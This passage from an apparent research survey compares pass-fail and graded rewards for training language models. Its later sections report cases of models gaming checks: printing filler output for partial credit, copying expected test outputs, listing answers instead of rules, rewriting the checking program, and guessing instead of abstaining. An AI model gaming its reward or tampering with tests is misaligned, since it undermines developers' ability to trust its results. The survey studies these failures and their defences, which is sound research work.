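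| Verifier | Reward-model score | HERO reward | Advantage, pass-fail | Advantage, HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 6 | 1.05 | 1.22 | 1.32 |
| Accepted | 2 | 0.95 | 1.22 | 1.12 |
| Rejected | 7 | 0.05 | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| Rejected | 4 | 0 | −0.82 | −0.81 |
| Rejected | 1 | −0.05 | −0.82 | −0.91 |

The third attempt has the highest reward-model score in the group, but its reward stays far below those of the accepted attempts. If the verifier wrongly rejected it, HERO still discourages a correct attempt, though slightly less than a pass-fail reward would.

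The reward model has much more influence when the verifier rejects every attempt in a group. If the group contained only the three rejected attempts, the pass-fail advantages would all be 0. HERO's would be 1.22, 0 and −1.22, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges small differences. The narrow bands therefore limit the damage from a bad reward-model score only in groups that contain both accepted and rejected attempts.

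Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with each reward. The table gives average accuracy on two sets of problems with hard-to-check answers. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer. The model scored 47.1% before reinforcement learning.

| Training problems | Verifier alone | Reward model alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 57.1 | 54.6 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 54.2 | 53.7 | 56.5 |
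| Half of each | 58.9 | 54.0 | 64.1 |

HERO's lead was largest when the verifier could check the training answers, so most of the gain can't come from crediting correct answers that the verifier missed. It more likely comes from groups in which every attempt failed or every attempt passed. In a separate test, grading the rejected attempts helped more than grading the accepted ones.

Keeping the scores in separate bands also mattered. On one of the two test sets, HERO reached 73.2%, compared with 61.0% for the verifier alone. A weighted average of the verifier's result and the reward model's score reached 60.2% to 61.4%, depending on the weights, so adding the reward model this way made almost no difference.

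Training on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone eventually collapsed. The average score rose from below 5 to over 30 within 100 steps, while accuracy on a standard mathematics test fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. The 53.7% in the table presumably comes from before the collapse. Training on easy-to-check problems with the same reward model did not collapse.

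### A score from the model's own probabilities

Xiao, Xu and Cao (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward*, do without a separate grader. Their method, CER, still needs a reference answer for each question, but the model's answer doesn't have to match it word for word. An answer scores highly if the reasoning that tends to lead to it also tends to lead to the reference. Suppose the model has written M pieces of reasoning, s_1 to s_M, and π(a|s_j) is the probability that it gives answer a after the j-th. If a* is the reference answer, the reward for a is

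R(a) = Σ_j π(a|s_j) · π(a*|s_j) / Σ_j π(a|s_j).

One of their examples asks whether quantum physics is deterministic, with "No" as the reference answer. Here are the rewards that two pieces of reasoning would get, using invented probabilities.

| | "No" | "It is not deterministic" | "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability after the first reasoning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Probability after the second reasoning | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
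| Reward | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

An exact-match reward would give the paraphrase 0, but CER gives it 0.60, slightly more than it gives the reference answer. Near misses can also earn partial credit. On a counting problem whose answer was 14, the model's answer of 14 earned 0.752, 13 earned 0.313 and 94 earned 0.00004.

Xiao and colleagues prove that the average CER equals the model's chance of giving exactly the reference answer. In the example, both are 0.35 if the two pieces of reasoning are equally likely. CER and exact match still train the model differently, because each update treats the scores as fixed numbers. CER reinforces the paraphrase, since its score of 0.60 is above the average, while exact match discourages it. But if the model is very unlikely to give the reference answer after any of its reasoning, all the CER scores are close to zero, so CER helps little with the hardest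 problems.

The next table compares CER with three pass-fail rewards: exact match, hand-written rules that also accept equivalent expressions, and a small judge model trained to check answers. The figures are average accuracy on four mathematics tests and two general ones.

| Training questions and model | Exact match | Rules | Judge model | CER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, Qwen3-4B | 46.5 | 47.6 | 47.7 | 48.7 |
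| General, Qwen3-8B | 49.5 | 51.7 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 40.5 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.6 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 44.7 | 51.1 | 50.3 | 50.8 |

After training on mathematics, CER was 6 to 7 points ahead of exact match but slightly behind the rules. Most of that lead probably comes from recognising correct answers written in a different form, which a better pass-fail checker can also do. On general questions, CER led the best pass-fail reward by 0.5 to 1 point. This may be a real benefit of grading, but the paper gives no error bars for these averages. Training the smaller model also took longer with CER, at 67 hours compared with 55 for the rules.

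### Yes-or-no criteria that add up to a score

Medical advice and other open-ended writing rarely have a single reference answer to match. A rubric instead lists criteria that a good answer to a particular question should meet. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into a reward for reinforcement learning. A judge model decides whether the answer meets criterion j, which makes c_j either 1 or 0, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

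r = (w_1·c_1 + … + w_k·c_k) / (w_1 + … + w_k).

Each criterion is pass-fail, but the total is graded. With only one criterion, the formula reduces to an ordinary pass-fail reward.

One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first because rapid correction is risky. The rubric has two essential criteria with a weight of 1 each, three important ones (0.7 each), an optional one (0.3) and one for avoiding a common mistake (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that applies the formula correctly, uses the patient's data and recommends the full 780 could still score 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, whereas a reward that required every criterion would give it zero.

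Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with several rewards and tested it on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians. The model scored 23.9% when its reward was a judge's direct rating from 1 to 10, and 31.7% when the judge could also see a reference answer. It scored 35.9% when the judge instead used a rubric written with the help of the reference answer. With the rubric, the judge read all the criteria and gave one overall rating rather than adding up the criteria. The comparison is evidence that explicit criteria help a judge, but it doesn't show whether a pass-fail reward would have done better, because all of these rewards are graded.

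The exact weights seem to matter little. In another of their tests, a rubric that ignored differences in importance gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for the weighted rubric. *RUBAS* (2026), which applies rubrics to the safety of AI agents, likewise found that fixed weights did about as well as weights the judge chose for each task.

The choice of criteria matters more. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) kept the training method fixed and changed only where the rubrics came from. Training on rubrics written by other models gave better results on several tests than training on a benchmark's own rubric, so even criteria that match the test exactly may not be the best to train on. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises the criteria and their weights during training, and freezing both lowered its score on the hardest HealthBench questions by 3.17 points. Adding up scores on separate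 criteria can count the same thing twice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) classifies 11.3% of its rubric criteria as duplicates and another 7.2% as about formatting. Its method has the judge assess related criteria together.

*Reward and Guidance through Rubrics* (2025) includes a pass-fail comparison. Qwen2.5-7B did better on a broad knowledge test when trained with a rubric than when trained with a reward of 0 or 1 for the final result. The 0-or-1 reward gave most groups no useful signal. The rubric also beat a direct numerical rating, which was available for every answer but noisy.

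### What a noisy judge does to each reward

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Soft-SVeRL* when a checklist should be more reliable than a single verdict on the whole answer. Their reward is the share of K checklist items that the judge considers satisfied. If the judge's errors on different items are independent, the variance of this share is at most 1/(4K). For six items the limit is about 0.04, compared with 0.25 for a single pass-fail verdict. However, incomplete answers receive partial credit, and a longer checklist does not remove that bias.

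They take the ideal reward to be 1 for a fully correct answer and 0 for any other, and ask which judge leads to an update closer to the ideal one. For fully correct answers, the checklist wins if the judge recognises a satisfied item at least as reliably as a correct whole answer. For other answers, it is sure to win if

(1 − q′ + (p′ + q′ − 1)·Δ)² + 1/(4K) ≤ 1 − q.

Here q is the chance that the single verdict rejects an incorrect answer, p′ is the chance that the judge approves a satisfied item, q′ is the chance that it rejects an unsatisfied one, and Δ is the share of items that the answer satisfies. Dash and colleagues measured q at 66%, p′ at 87% and q′ at 72% for the judge GPT-OSS-20B. At these rates, with six items, the condition holds for incorrect answers that satisfy at most two items. For an incorrect answer that satisfies five, the single verdict is closer to the ideal. The theorem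 counts all partial credit for incorrect answers as an error, so it leaves out the benefit of partial credit to a model that never fully succeeds.

A developer can also turn a checklist into a pass-fail reward by requiring the judge to approve every item. Suppose the judge's errors are independent, and it approves 90% of satisfied items and 30% of unsatisfied ones, which is close to the measured rates.

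| Items satisfied out of six | Average share approved | Chance that the judge approves all six |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.80 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.07% |

The errors narrow the range of the graded scores but keep their average order. Under the pass-fail reward, almost half of the perfect answers earn no reward, and nearly a fifth of the near misses earn full reward. Neither reward is clearly better at separating perfect answers from near misses, since the difference in average reward is about 0.8 times the typical random variation for both. The rewards differ more on weaker answers, where the graded reward also separates those that satisfy three items from those that satisfy none. This helps if no attempt satisfies all six items, but may distract the model if many do.

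In practice, a judge's errors on different rubric items are often correlated. A judge biased toward a confident tone may approve several items that the same answer doesn't satisfy, and averaging then removes less of the error. Consistent mistakes are also easier for a model to exploit than random ones.

Dash and colleagues tested the theory by training Cohere's Command R7B to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Language models judged its responses during training, but a program could check the final results on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts. The model scored 73.9% on IFEval before this training.

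| Judge during training | Single pass-fail verdict | Share of checklist items |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 80.8 | 84.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.6 | 85.0 |

The checklist clearly helped with the weaker judge, by about 18 prompts. With the stronger judge, the single verdict did better by about three prompts, too few to mean much. This fits the prediction that a checklist helps most when single verdicts are noisy, but the checklist changed both the number of judgments and the shape of the reward. Requiring the judge to approve every item would have separated these two effects.

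*AdvancedIF* (2025) compared pass-fail and graded rewards for instruction following. Rewarding only answers that met every rubric criterion gave an overall score of 58.1, rewarding the share of criteria met gave 53.6, and averaging the two rewards gave 55.7. The paper suggests that the graded reward may suffer more from the judge's mistakes on individual criteria. It also notes that the benchmark, like the pass-fail reward, rewards meeting all the criteria. The second explanation seems stronger, because the pass-fail reward relied on the same individual judgments, and a single mistake could flip its result.

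Better checklists mattered more than a better judge in some of Dash and colleagues' runs. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, the model reached 75.1% after 200 steps of training with checklists it had written itself before training, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements. Replacing the judge with GPT-OSS-120B raised the score with DeepSeek-R1's checklists only to 84.0%.

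### When the model judges its own answers

In Soft-SVeRL itself, the model being trained also serves as the judge. This removes the need for a second model, but an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient. Without safeguards, the model's IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps as it learned to approve almost everything.

Dash and colleagues added three safeguards. The model votes several times on each item, it keeps training as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent answers, and a penalty discourages "yes" votes on answers that failed the checklist. With all three, the model reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The gain is modest, and the model still relies on the labelled examples for some outside information about what counts as correct.

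CER also takes its scores from the model in training, but the reference answer prevents this failure. The average CER equals the model's chance of giving the reference answer, so the model can't raise that average just by becoming more lenient.

### A pass-fail reward for factual accuracy

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found that a pass-fail reward worked better than a graded one for long factual answers, even though most such answers mix true and false claims and so seem well suited to partial credit. For the pass-fail reward, a judge model compares the whole answer with passages from relevant web pages and gives 0 if the answer contradicts them anywhere and 1 otherwise. The graded alternative, VeriScore, splits the answer into separate claims and rewards the share that the passages support.

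Suppose an answer contains nine true claims and one false one. Its graded reward is 0.9, and adding ten obvious truths raises that to 0.95. Under the pass-fail reward, the padding doesn't change the reward, and the model has to remove or correct the false claim to pass.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests.

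| | Before training | Graded (VeriScore) | Pass-fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers | 61.9% | 40.6% | 37.5% |
| Wrong answers to short questions | 60.6% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| AlpacaEval | 54.7 | 42.2 | 53.9 |

The pass-fail and graded rewards removed a similar share of false claims from long answers, but the graded reward made answers to general requests much worse. Under the graded reward, the model drifted towards vague statements that were safely true. After pass-fail training, biographies contained an average of 13.6 claims instead of 30.0, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The pass-fail reward's large lead on short questions is probably due in part to the separate choice to give "I don't know" the full reward.

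An attempt fails if the judge finds any contradiction with the passages, but claims that the passages don't mention can pass. Some attempts can therefore pass from the start, even though the model initially makes many false claims.

The two rewards differ in judging procedure as well as shape, so Chen and colleagues also tried a graded rating from 0 to 10 by the same judge that gave the pass-fail verdicts. The model learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. Converting VeriScore to pass-fail with a threshold of 0.5 did not preserve answer quality either. A pass-fail reward evidently needs a suitable threshold and a judge that reads the whole answer. It also needs a strong enough penalty for moving away from the starting model, because when the penalty was too weak, the model avoided errors by writing very short, uninformative answers.

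### Two levels or three for translations

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R3S*, report a much smaller difference between the two rewards. Their model translates English mathematics problems into five other languages and learns to reason in those languages. To score a translation, the model tries the translated problem six times. The pass-fail reward is 1 if at least one attempt gives the right answer. The graded version has three levels:

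- 1 if accuracy on the translation is less than 20 percentage points below accuracy on the English original
- 0.5 if it is lower than that but above zero
- 0 if every attempt fails.

Qwen3-1.7B averaged 46.8% accuracy on problems in the five languages when trained with the graded reward, and 47.4% with the pass-fail reward. The paper tests only this model and gives no error bars. The 0.6-point gap is close to a tie by the paper's own standard. When changing the length of the hints used elsewhere in training shifted the result by 0.5 points, Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that hint length hardly mattered.

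Their explanation for why grading didn't help is still plausible. Six attempts give only a rough estimate of accuracy, and the graded reward compares two such estimates. Suppose a translation is perfect and the model solves the problem half the time in either language. Even though the method uses only problems that the model solved in at least two of six attempts in English, the graded reward would give this translation less than full marks about 22% of the time by chance. The pass-fail reward would wrongly give it 0 only 1.6% of the time. But the pass-fail reward cannot distinguish a perfect translation from one that leaves the problem barely solvable.

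Making the pass-fail reward more accurate had a larger effect than changing the number of reward levels. Without the rule about solving the English original, 31.3% of correct translations earned 0, often because the model couldn't solve the problem in any language. The rule cut that share to 5.2%. In a simpler version of the method, the rule raised the share of correct answers in the right language from 44.1% to 45.8%, a gain nearly three times the gap between the two-level and three-level rewards.

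## How partial credit and pass-fail rewards are gamed

### Credit for programs that merely run

The clearest case of gamed partial credit is the Lua experiment in *Agnostics*, where a reward of 0.2 for any program that ran without an error ended up going to programs that just printed "0". This reduced the number of problems the trained models could fully solve in one attempt.

| Reward in training | Codeforces problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
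|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 24.8% | 23.0% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.3% | 18.6% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.6% | 20.2% |

On the Codeforces problems, the models trained with partial credit solved little more than half as many as the pass-fail models. The drop on LiveCodeBench is less certain, because two repeats of the pass-fail run scored 19.9% and 21.6%.

Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability p and earns nothing if it fails. A filler program with a sure 0.2 then pays better whenever p is below 20%, and this model started at 11% on LiveCodeBench in Lua. But honest failures often run without an error too, and then they also earn the credit. If a share c of them do, and the credit is k, an honest attempt earns p + (1 − p)·c·k on average, and the filler pays better when

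p < k(1 − c)/(1 − kc).

With k = 0.2, the break-even point drops to 11% if half of the failed honest attempts still run, and to 2.4% if nine in ten do. Credit for running is therefore riskiest when the model has trouble writing programs that run, which is also when developers are most likely to want it.

*Agnostics* also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, which are included with the problem. The models learned to copy the expected outputs into the program and call the result a draft, and *Agnostics* went back to pass-fail rewards.

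*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) gives much more reward for the same behaviour. Its correctness score is 0.2 if a program parses, 0.4 if it runs, 0.6 if it prints anything, and 0.6 + 0.4·k/T if it passes k of T tests. Correctness makes up 60% of the total reward and security the other 40%. A program that prints "0" contains nothing insecure, so its total is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76, compared with 1 for a correct and secure program. Sijwali and Saha rewarded any output because, in earlier tests, about a quarter of the failed programs printed nothing, and some of those had computed a value and only lacked the line to print it.

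The results come from just 20 prompts. A small model that had learned by imitation wrote valid Python for 45% of them, and the best reinforcement-learning run raised this to 60%. Two other runs lowered it to 15% and 25%. Only the best run passed any tests, and it did so on one prompt. Sijwali and Saha call this a pilot study. It did not include a pass-fail reward, but they plan to compare against one. They do not report how many programs printed filler, so the study can't show whether the models gamed the 0.6.

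### Credit for answers that look like physics

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 2,268 physics problems, some with diagrams. The pass-fail reward was 1 for a correct final answer, with a tolerance of 1% for numbers. The graded reward started from the same 1 or 0 and added

- 0.10 for putting an answer in the required box
- 0.15 for units that the checking program recognised
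- 0.20 for a fraction that algebra software could read.

It subtracted 0.25 if the answer broke a conservation law, such as conservation of energy, and capped the total at 1. The table gives accuracy on four sets of open-ended problems after the same number of training steps.

| Benchmark | Before training | Pass-fail | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| OlympiadBench (physics) | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% |
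| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% |

The pass-fail reward did better than the graded reward on three of the four, by up to 8.9 points, and roughly tied with it on the last. On multiple-choice questions, the graded reward was ahead by at most 0.6 points.

A wrong answer could earn at most 0.45 and a correct one at least 0.85, so the extra credit never put a wrong answer above a correct one. Yang compared pairs of attempts at the same problem and found that the extra credit changed the order in 14.3% of them. Both answers were wrong in 87% of the reordered pairs.

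One of Yang's examples shows what such a ranking rewards. Four of eight attempts give the correct answer, 19.6 newtons. The table lists the advantages of the other four, and what they would be if those four were the whole group.

| Wrong attempt | Graded reward | Advantage, pass-fail | Advantage, graded | Graded, if no attempt is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −1 | −0.45 | 1.23 |
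| 42.0, with a fraction but no units | 0.30 | −1 | −0.83 | 0.31 |
| 19.8, with units but no fraction | 0.25 | −1 | −0.96 | 0 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1 | −1.59 | −1.54 |

The answer 19.8 is just outside the tolerance, yet training discourages it twice as strongly as a neatly written 42.0. If no attempt is correct, training reinforces the 42.0, while a pass-fail reward would leave the model unchanged.

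The largest accuracy gap, 8.9 points on PhysReason, is also the least reliable. Yang trained three models with the pass-fail reward and only one with the graded reward. The pass-fail model used in the comparison scored about 11 points lower on PhysReason than the other two pass-fail models, so luck alone can move that score by more than the gap. The three pass-fail models were much more consistent on OlympiadBench and PhysOlym-A, so the gaps there, 4.9 and 6.4 points, are more convincing. Yang blames the credit given for format, which is plausible, but did not test the reward's components separately.

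### Tests that accept wrong programs

A pass-fail reward gives no credit for filler, but a model can still game it if the check accepts wrong work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes false passes, which reinforce wrong programs, from false failures, which discourage correct ones. Some false passes occur by accident because too few tests were run to catch the error, and others occur because the model exploits a weakness in the check.

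Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how often false passes are possible. Rajan asked language models to write fixes that passed the tests without solving the problem, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. A fix counted as a success if it passed the tests but behaved differently from the reference solution on any input tried. For Sonnet 5.5, the difference affected a case described in the bug report on 21.8% of the tasks.

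Those models were trying to cheat, but Rajan also examined 873 fixes from a public training set, written by an agent that was supposed to solve the problem. All had passed their tests, and all differed in wording from the reference. On a case described in the bug report, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% wrong. Some fixes checked for the tests' inputs and returned prepared answers. When a second model reviewed the same cases, both models judged 6.4% of the fixes wrong, and at least one judged 10.5% wrong, but no person checked the verdicts. False failures may be even more common on hard tasks. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit in which the tests for at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark rejected correct solutions.

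Training on weak tests does not always do much harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small model on 250 simple Python problems with a pass-fail reward, using either the original three or so tests per problem or about a hundred generated ones. The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward, but the model trained with them scored only 0.2 points lower on new problems, and Zhang could rule out an average loss of more than about 0.75 points.

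According to Zhang, training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it new ones. The share of false passes did not grow over 400 steps, and untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. When a group contains both true and false passes, they earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the false ones. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every pass was false.

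Longer training on a different task had a much worse result. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave a model descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones go east, such as "trains with a red car". The verifier checked only whether the answer sorted those particular trains correctly, so a list of the eastbound trains would pass without containing any rule.

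To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues gave the trains new names and checked the answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list doesn't. When the original check supplied the reward in training, scores on the two checks rose together for about 250 steps and then separated. After 500 steps, the model scored about 3.5 points higher (out of 10) on the original check than on the stricter one with renamed trains. When the stricter check supplied the reward, no gap appeared.

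The two studies used different models, but the kind of mistake probably matters more. A list works on every train problem, so reinforcing it on one makes it more likely on the others. Zhang's wrong programs shared no such trick. On the problem with the most persistent false passes, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different.

### Correct results by the wrong route

The lists of trains were factually correct but did not answer the question. *TritonRL* (2025) describes a similar problem with programs for graphics chips. The task was to write a fast routine from scratch, but models could pass the tests by calling a ready-made one from a library. More tests of the output would not catch this, because the output is correct.

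*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mathematics, comparing the final number with the known answer leaves almost nothing to exploit. That is true if the developer wants only the number, but not if the goal is sound reasoning, since a lucky guess also passes.

### When the model can change the test

Khalifa and colleagues built a task in which a model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, but can also rewrite the puzzle or the program that checks the answer. The pass-fail reward depends on that program.

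Only two of the eight models trained this way learned to tamper. Khalifa and colleagues then had the other six imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model before reinforcement learning. A pass-fail filter had kept every solution that passed the test, including the 1.2% that passed by tampering. The pass-fail reward then increased tampering in two of the six, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. At their peak they tampered in 80 to 90% of attempts, and they became worse at solving the real puzzle. Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever tampered.

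### Smaller credit, caps and full-pass conditions

Smaller partial credit lowers the break-even point, so with a credit of 0.02, filler beats an honest attempt only if that attempt has less than a 2% chance of success. But GRPO undoes part of this by dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose 15 of 32 attempts print filler, 16 crash and one is correct. With a credit of 0.2, each filler program gets an advantage of 0.40, and together they outweigh the correct program's 4.72. With a credit of 0.02, filler falls below the average reward and gets −0.12. If the correct program had crashed instead, each filler program would get 1.06 with either credit. Small credit therefore protects against filler only on problems the model sometimes solves.

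Yang caps the reward at 1, so polished formatting can't raise one correct answer above another, but a wrong answer can still earn up to 0.45. A full-pass condition, such as the one in *H²R*, is stricter. It grades the reasoning only if the final answer is correct, so filler can't earn credit for a wrong answer, but a genuine near miss also earns nothing. *RefineRL* gives partial credit, but it counts only the tests passed before the first failure and squares that fraction. A program that always prints "0" and passes the first of ten tests but fails the second earns 0.01.

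### Better checks

Hidden tests stop a model from copying expected outputs it can see in the problem. They don't help if there are too few of them, because a wrong program that passes the hidden tests will pass every time the model writes it.

Adding tests can make correct programs fail, and a pass-fail reward is especially sensitive to these false failures. If each test has a 0.1% chance of being faulty, 9.5% of problems with 100 tests have at least one faulty test, which can leave a correct program with no reward. Under a graded reward, a correct program loses only 1% of the marks for one faulty test. Such faults are common in practice. Of the 2,821 false passes that Zhang examined, only 48% were confirmed as wrong programs. Many of the others failed the extra tests for reasons such as invalid inputs or time limits. In Rajan's audit, 61.9% of the new tests written by a language model failed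 on the reference fix. Running every new test on a known correct solution before using it catches this mistake.

Developers can also look for weaknesses before training. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes probing a verifier with faulty answers to see which it accepts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and ran them on both sets of tests. The problems with false passes were largely the ones where false passes were later rewarded during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

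If a program can detect tampering, it can reduce the reward for a tampered pass. Khalifa and colleagues tried rewards of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 for such passes. All three eventually brought tampering below 20%, with lower rewards working better, and the model kept improving at the real puzzle. Even 0.75 can be low enough because in a group with three honest solutions, four tampered ones and a failure, the average reward is also 0.75, so tampering gains nothing. With a reward of 0.25, a tampered pass falls below the group's average. In a group with no honest solutions, however, tampering still scores higher than failing at all three reward levels.

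Telling the model not to change the tests reduced tampering faster, but the strict version of the instruction also brought honest solutions down to zero. Removing the tampered examples before the imitation stage worked best, keeping tampering near zero while the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) tested another defence on the same task, a second reward that a model learns from human demonstrations. Even when 10% of the demonstrations contained tampering, the trained model rarely tampered and solved nearly as many puzzles as one rewarded for true solutions.

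### Whether models resemble people paid for what is measurable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitasking theory of Holmstrom and Milgrom to AI systems. In their model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several qualities of its work. If w_i is the value of quality i to the principal and r_i its weight in the evaluation, the agent acts as if the quality were worth

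measured: λr_i + (1 − λ)w_i

unmeasured: (1 − λ)w_i,

where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives its behaviour. Take two equally valuable qualities, of which the evaluation measures one, and set λ to 0.5 and the other weights to 1. The agent then values them at 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of effort, it spends 80% of its effort on the measured one, when an even split would be best.

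Wang and Huang conclude that any optimized agent will neglect what its evaluation leaves out. They also argue that the neglect increases as agents get more tools, because the number of ways tools can interact grows faster than developers can add checks. They claim only that a model behaves as if it divides up its effort, not that it does so.

Zhang's results cast doubt on that assumption, at least for small models and simple problems. Rewarding only the first three tests improved correctness beyond them almost as much as rewarding a hundred, so practice at the measured part evidently helped with the unmeasured part. Multitasking theory allows for this because it predicts neglect when two tasks compete for the same effort, but Wang and Huang assume that competition by fixing the budget in their model. In the train experiment, however, the original score kept rising after the model had stopped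 getting better at finding rules.

People already know how to lie about their own results, and many of the students in Cadsby and colleagues' word game did so within a few minutes. A model, however, has to produce an exploit during training before the reward can reinforce it. This may be why six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models did not start tampering when they were trained without examples of it.

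People and models also seem to cheat at different distances from the target. Students in the word game were more likely to make false claims the closer they were to the target, since each false word added only one to the total. A list of eastbound trains passes however hard the problem is, and models used such lists mostly on problems where an honest solution was hardest to reach. Of the 498 lists Helff and colleagues counted across all the models they tested, 458 were on the harder half of the problems. GPT-5 mini also used more of these shortcuts at higher reasoning settings. On 1,000 problems, it produced none at the lowest setting, 32 at the middle one and more than 80 at the highest.

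## Guessing and admitting ignorance under pass-fail rewards

A model that can't find the answer to a question can guess, which gives it a chance at the reward even when the check is accurate. Under a pass-fail reward, a wrong guess scores no lower than an honest "I don't know".

### When answering pays

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses L, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model would be right with probability p, answering earns on average

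p − (1 − p)·L,

which is above zero when

p > L/(1 + L).

| Penalty L | Confidence needed | Average reward for answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The first row is the ordinary pass-fail reward, under which any guess with a chance of being right beats abstaining.

Developers can also set the confidence threshold for answering by rewarding abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" earns t, answering has the higher expected reward when p, the probability of being right, is above t. A credit of 0.75 for abstaining therefore sets the same threshold as a penalty of 3 for wrong answers. The two schemes are equivalent under GRPO, because subtracting 0.75 from every reward and multiplying by 4 turns the first into the second, and neither operation changes GRPO's advantages. Full credit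 for "I don't know", as in Chen and colleagues' factuality reward, raises the threshold to 100%.

Training updates push a model in a similar direction, though the model doesn't make this calculation itself. The table shows the GRPO advantage of an "I don't know" answer in three groups of eight attempts.

| Group | Pass-fail reward | Reward with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 right, 1 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | −1.29 | −0.71 |
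| 1 right, 5 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | −0.38 | 0.71 |
| 6 wrong, 2 "I don't know" | 0 | 1.73 |

A pass-fail reward discourages a model from abstaining on a question if any of its attempts succeed. If every attempt fails, guessing and abstaining earn the same reward, so the model can't learn to guess from questions it always gets wrong. It learns to guess from questions it sometimes gets right, and may then guess on the others too.

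### The case against accuracy as a score

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who are always taking an exam. It defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements and traces their origin to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

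Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but they argue that the usual tests discourage this. They prove that abstaining is never the best response to a pass-fail grader, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used pass-fail grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth used a scale from 1 to 10, but might still score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer containing false claims.

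The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), tests how this affects a developer's choices. Four of the best models of late 2025 answered 4,326 short factual questions. Each then answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. The percentages below are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
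|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 28 | 61 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 44 | 42 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 47 | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 30 | 34 | 20 |

For all four models, a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check, but one who subtracts a point for each wrong answer would adopt it.

Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring in the question. When they told GPT-5 that abstaining earned half credit, its score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, even without the consistency check. For an open rubric with no penalty, they replaced the check with a procedure that picks the better of two answers and never abstains, so their report that the check no longer lowers accuracy there is less impressive than it sounds.

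### Objections to the argument

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but it does not show how much of the problem comes from scoring. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Evaluations affect models through developers, who choose data, methods and models partly by their scores. A pass-fail reward in training affects the model directly, so the argument is stronger for training rewards than for benchmarks.

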